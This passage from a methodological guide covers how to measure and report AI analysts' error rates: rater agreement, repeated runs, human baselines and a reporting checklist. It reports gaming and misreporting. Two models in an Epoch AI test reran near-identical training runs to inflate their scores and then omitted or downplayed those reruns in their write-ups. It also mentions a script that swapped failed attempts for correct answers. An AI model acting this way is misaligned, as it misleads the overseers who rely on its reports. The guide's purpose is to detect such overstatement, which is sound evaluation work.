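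An agent editor read the code of three other submissions and found a real problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Three cases are too few to establish an error rate. A script written to test a criticism can itself be wrong, but a person can inspect the script and its output, which makes a false alarm much easier to recognise.

Tests of a checker should always include some good work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment reviewed their own drafts many times and never recommended acceptance, which agrees with the human verdicts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

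### Raters, repeated runs and human baselines

When people judge the outputs, at least two of them should rate the same cases independently, to show how much of the error rate is a matter of opinion. Kohler and colleagues' two reviewers, for example, agreed in only about half of the cases they both judged. Judgements of overall quality are also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading AI conference reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

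A high rate of agreement can mislead when errors are rare. Two raters who each mark 5% of statements as wrong completely at random will still agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because they both mark nearly everything as right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 95% of statements, kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reporting how often raters were unsure also helps. In the Kosmos evaluation, the researchers clarified ambiguous statements and then asked for a definite verdict. This makes the final percentage simpler but leaves out how many statements were too vague to check as written, and that vagueness is itself a fault.

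AI analysts can give different answers to the same question, so each case needs several runs. An analyst with a 10% error rate might always fail on the same tenth of papers, or it might fail on any paper a tenth of the time. A single run per paper can't distinguish the two. Taking the majority answer of three runs would cut the error rate to about 3% if the analyst fails on any paper a tenth of the time, but it wouldn't help if the analyst always fails on the same papers. A report should therefore give both the average error rate over all runs and the share of cases the analyst got right every time. It also shouldn't count ten runs on each of ten papers as 100 independent cases, just as it shouldn't count 34 statements from one report as 34 independent cases.

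Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. In the trial with 103 teams, even the human-only teams missed more than three-quarters of the errors the organisers knew about, so an AI analyst that missed half would do better. Recent comparisons have mixed results. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that language models beat people at spotting methodological errors in clinical studies, with Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six current models on its own work tasks and none met the standard it expects of employees.

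These results probably differ because finding a known type of flaw in a finished study is a narrower task than producing work that an employer would accept. A human baseline is most useful if the people get the same materials, time and scoring as the AI, and if the raters don't know whose work they are judging.

### Reports that claim more than the work supports

An AI analyst can do every calculation correctly and still mislead its reader about the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that shows how. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would match a recent human-designed one they had never seen.

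Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded parts that were out of scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had nevertheless reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. The logs show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

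Reporting only the best of several runs can make a method look much better than it is. Suppose a method has no effect and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. Readers can correct for this only if they know that there were ten runs.

Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A checker who only tested each statement for accuracy would therefore find no errors, even though the write-ups leave out the reruns and the earlier work the method was based on. To catch such omissions, the checker has to start from the log, list what a reader would need to know, and see whether the write-up includes it. For each main claim, the checker can record whether the log supports it fully, supports a weaker version, or doesn't support it. The share of claims in the last two groups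 is the overstatement rate.

This is slow work, and Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully. The checking would be easier if the software had to record every run automatically, because the checker would not have to rely on the AI's own account of what it tried.

### A reporting checklist

A report on an AI analyst's error rate should state:

- **System:** the model and its version, the software around it, the exact instructions, and whether it could see the published result
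- **Unit:** what counts as one case, how many cases there were, and how many failed or dropped out
- **Errors:** the number of each type and severity, and who graded them
- **Reference standard:** who or what supplied the right answer, what the raters could see, and how they settled disagreements
- **Sampling:** how the checkers chose the outputs, and whether they included some that the analyst had not flagged
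- **Uncertainty:** a 95% interval that allows for several cases coming from the same paper, report or system
- **Flags:** the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, and the share of flags that would be right at a realistic rate of real errors
- **Consistency:** the number of runs per case, the average result, and the share of cases that were right every time
- **Human baseline:** how people did on the same cases under the same conditions
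- **Overstatement:** the share of main claims that went beyond the log, and any attempts that the analyst left out of its write-up
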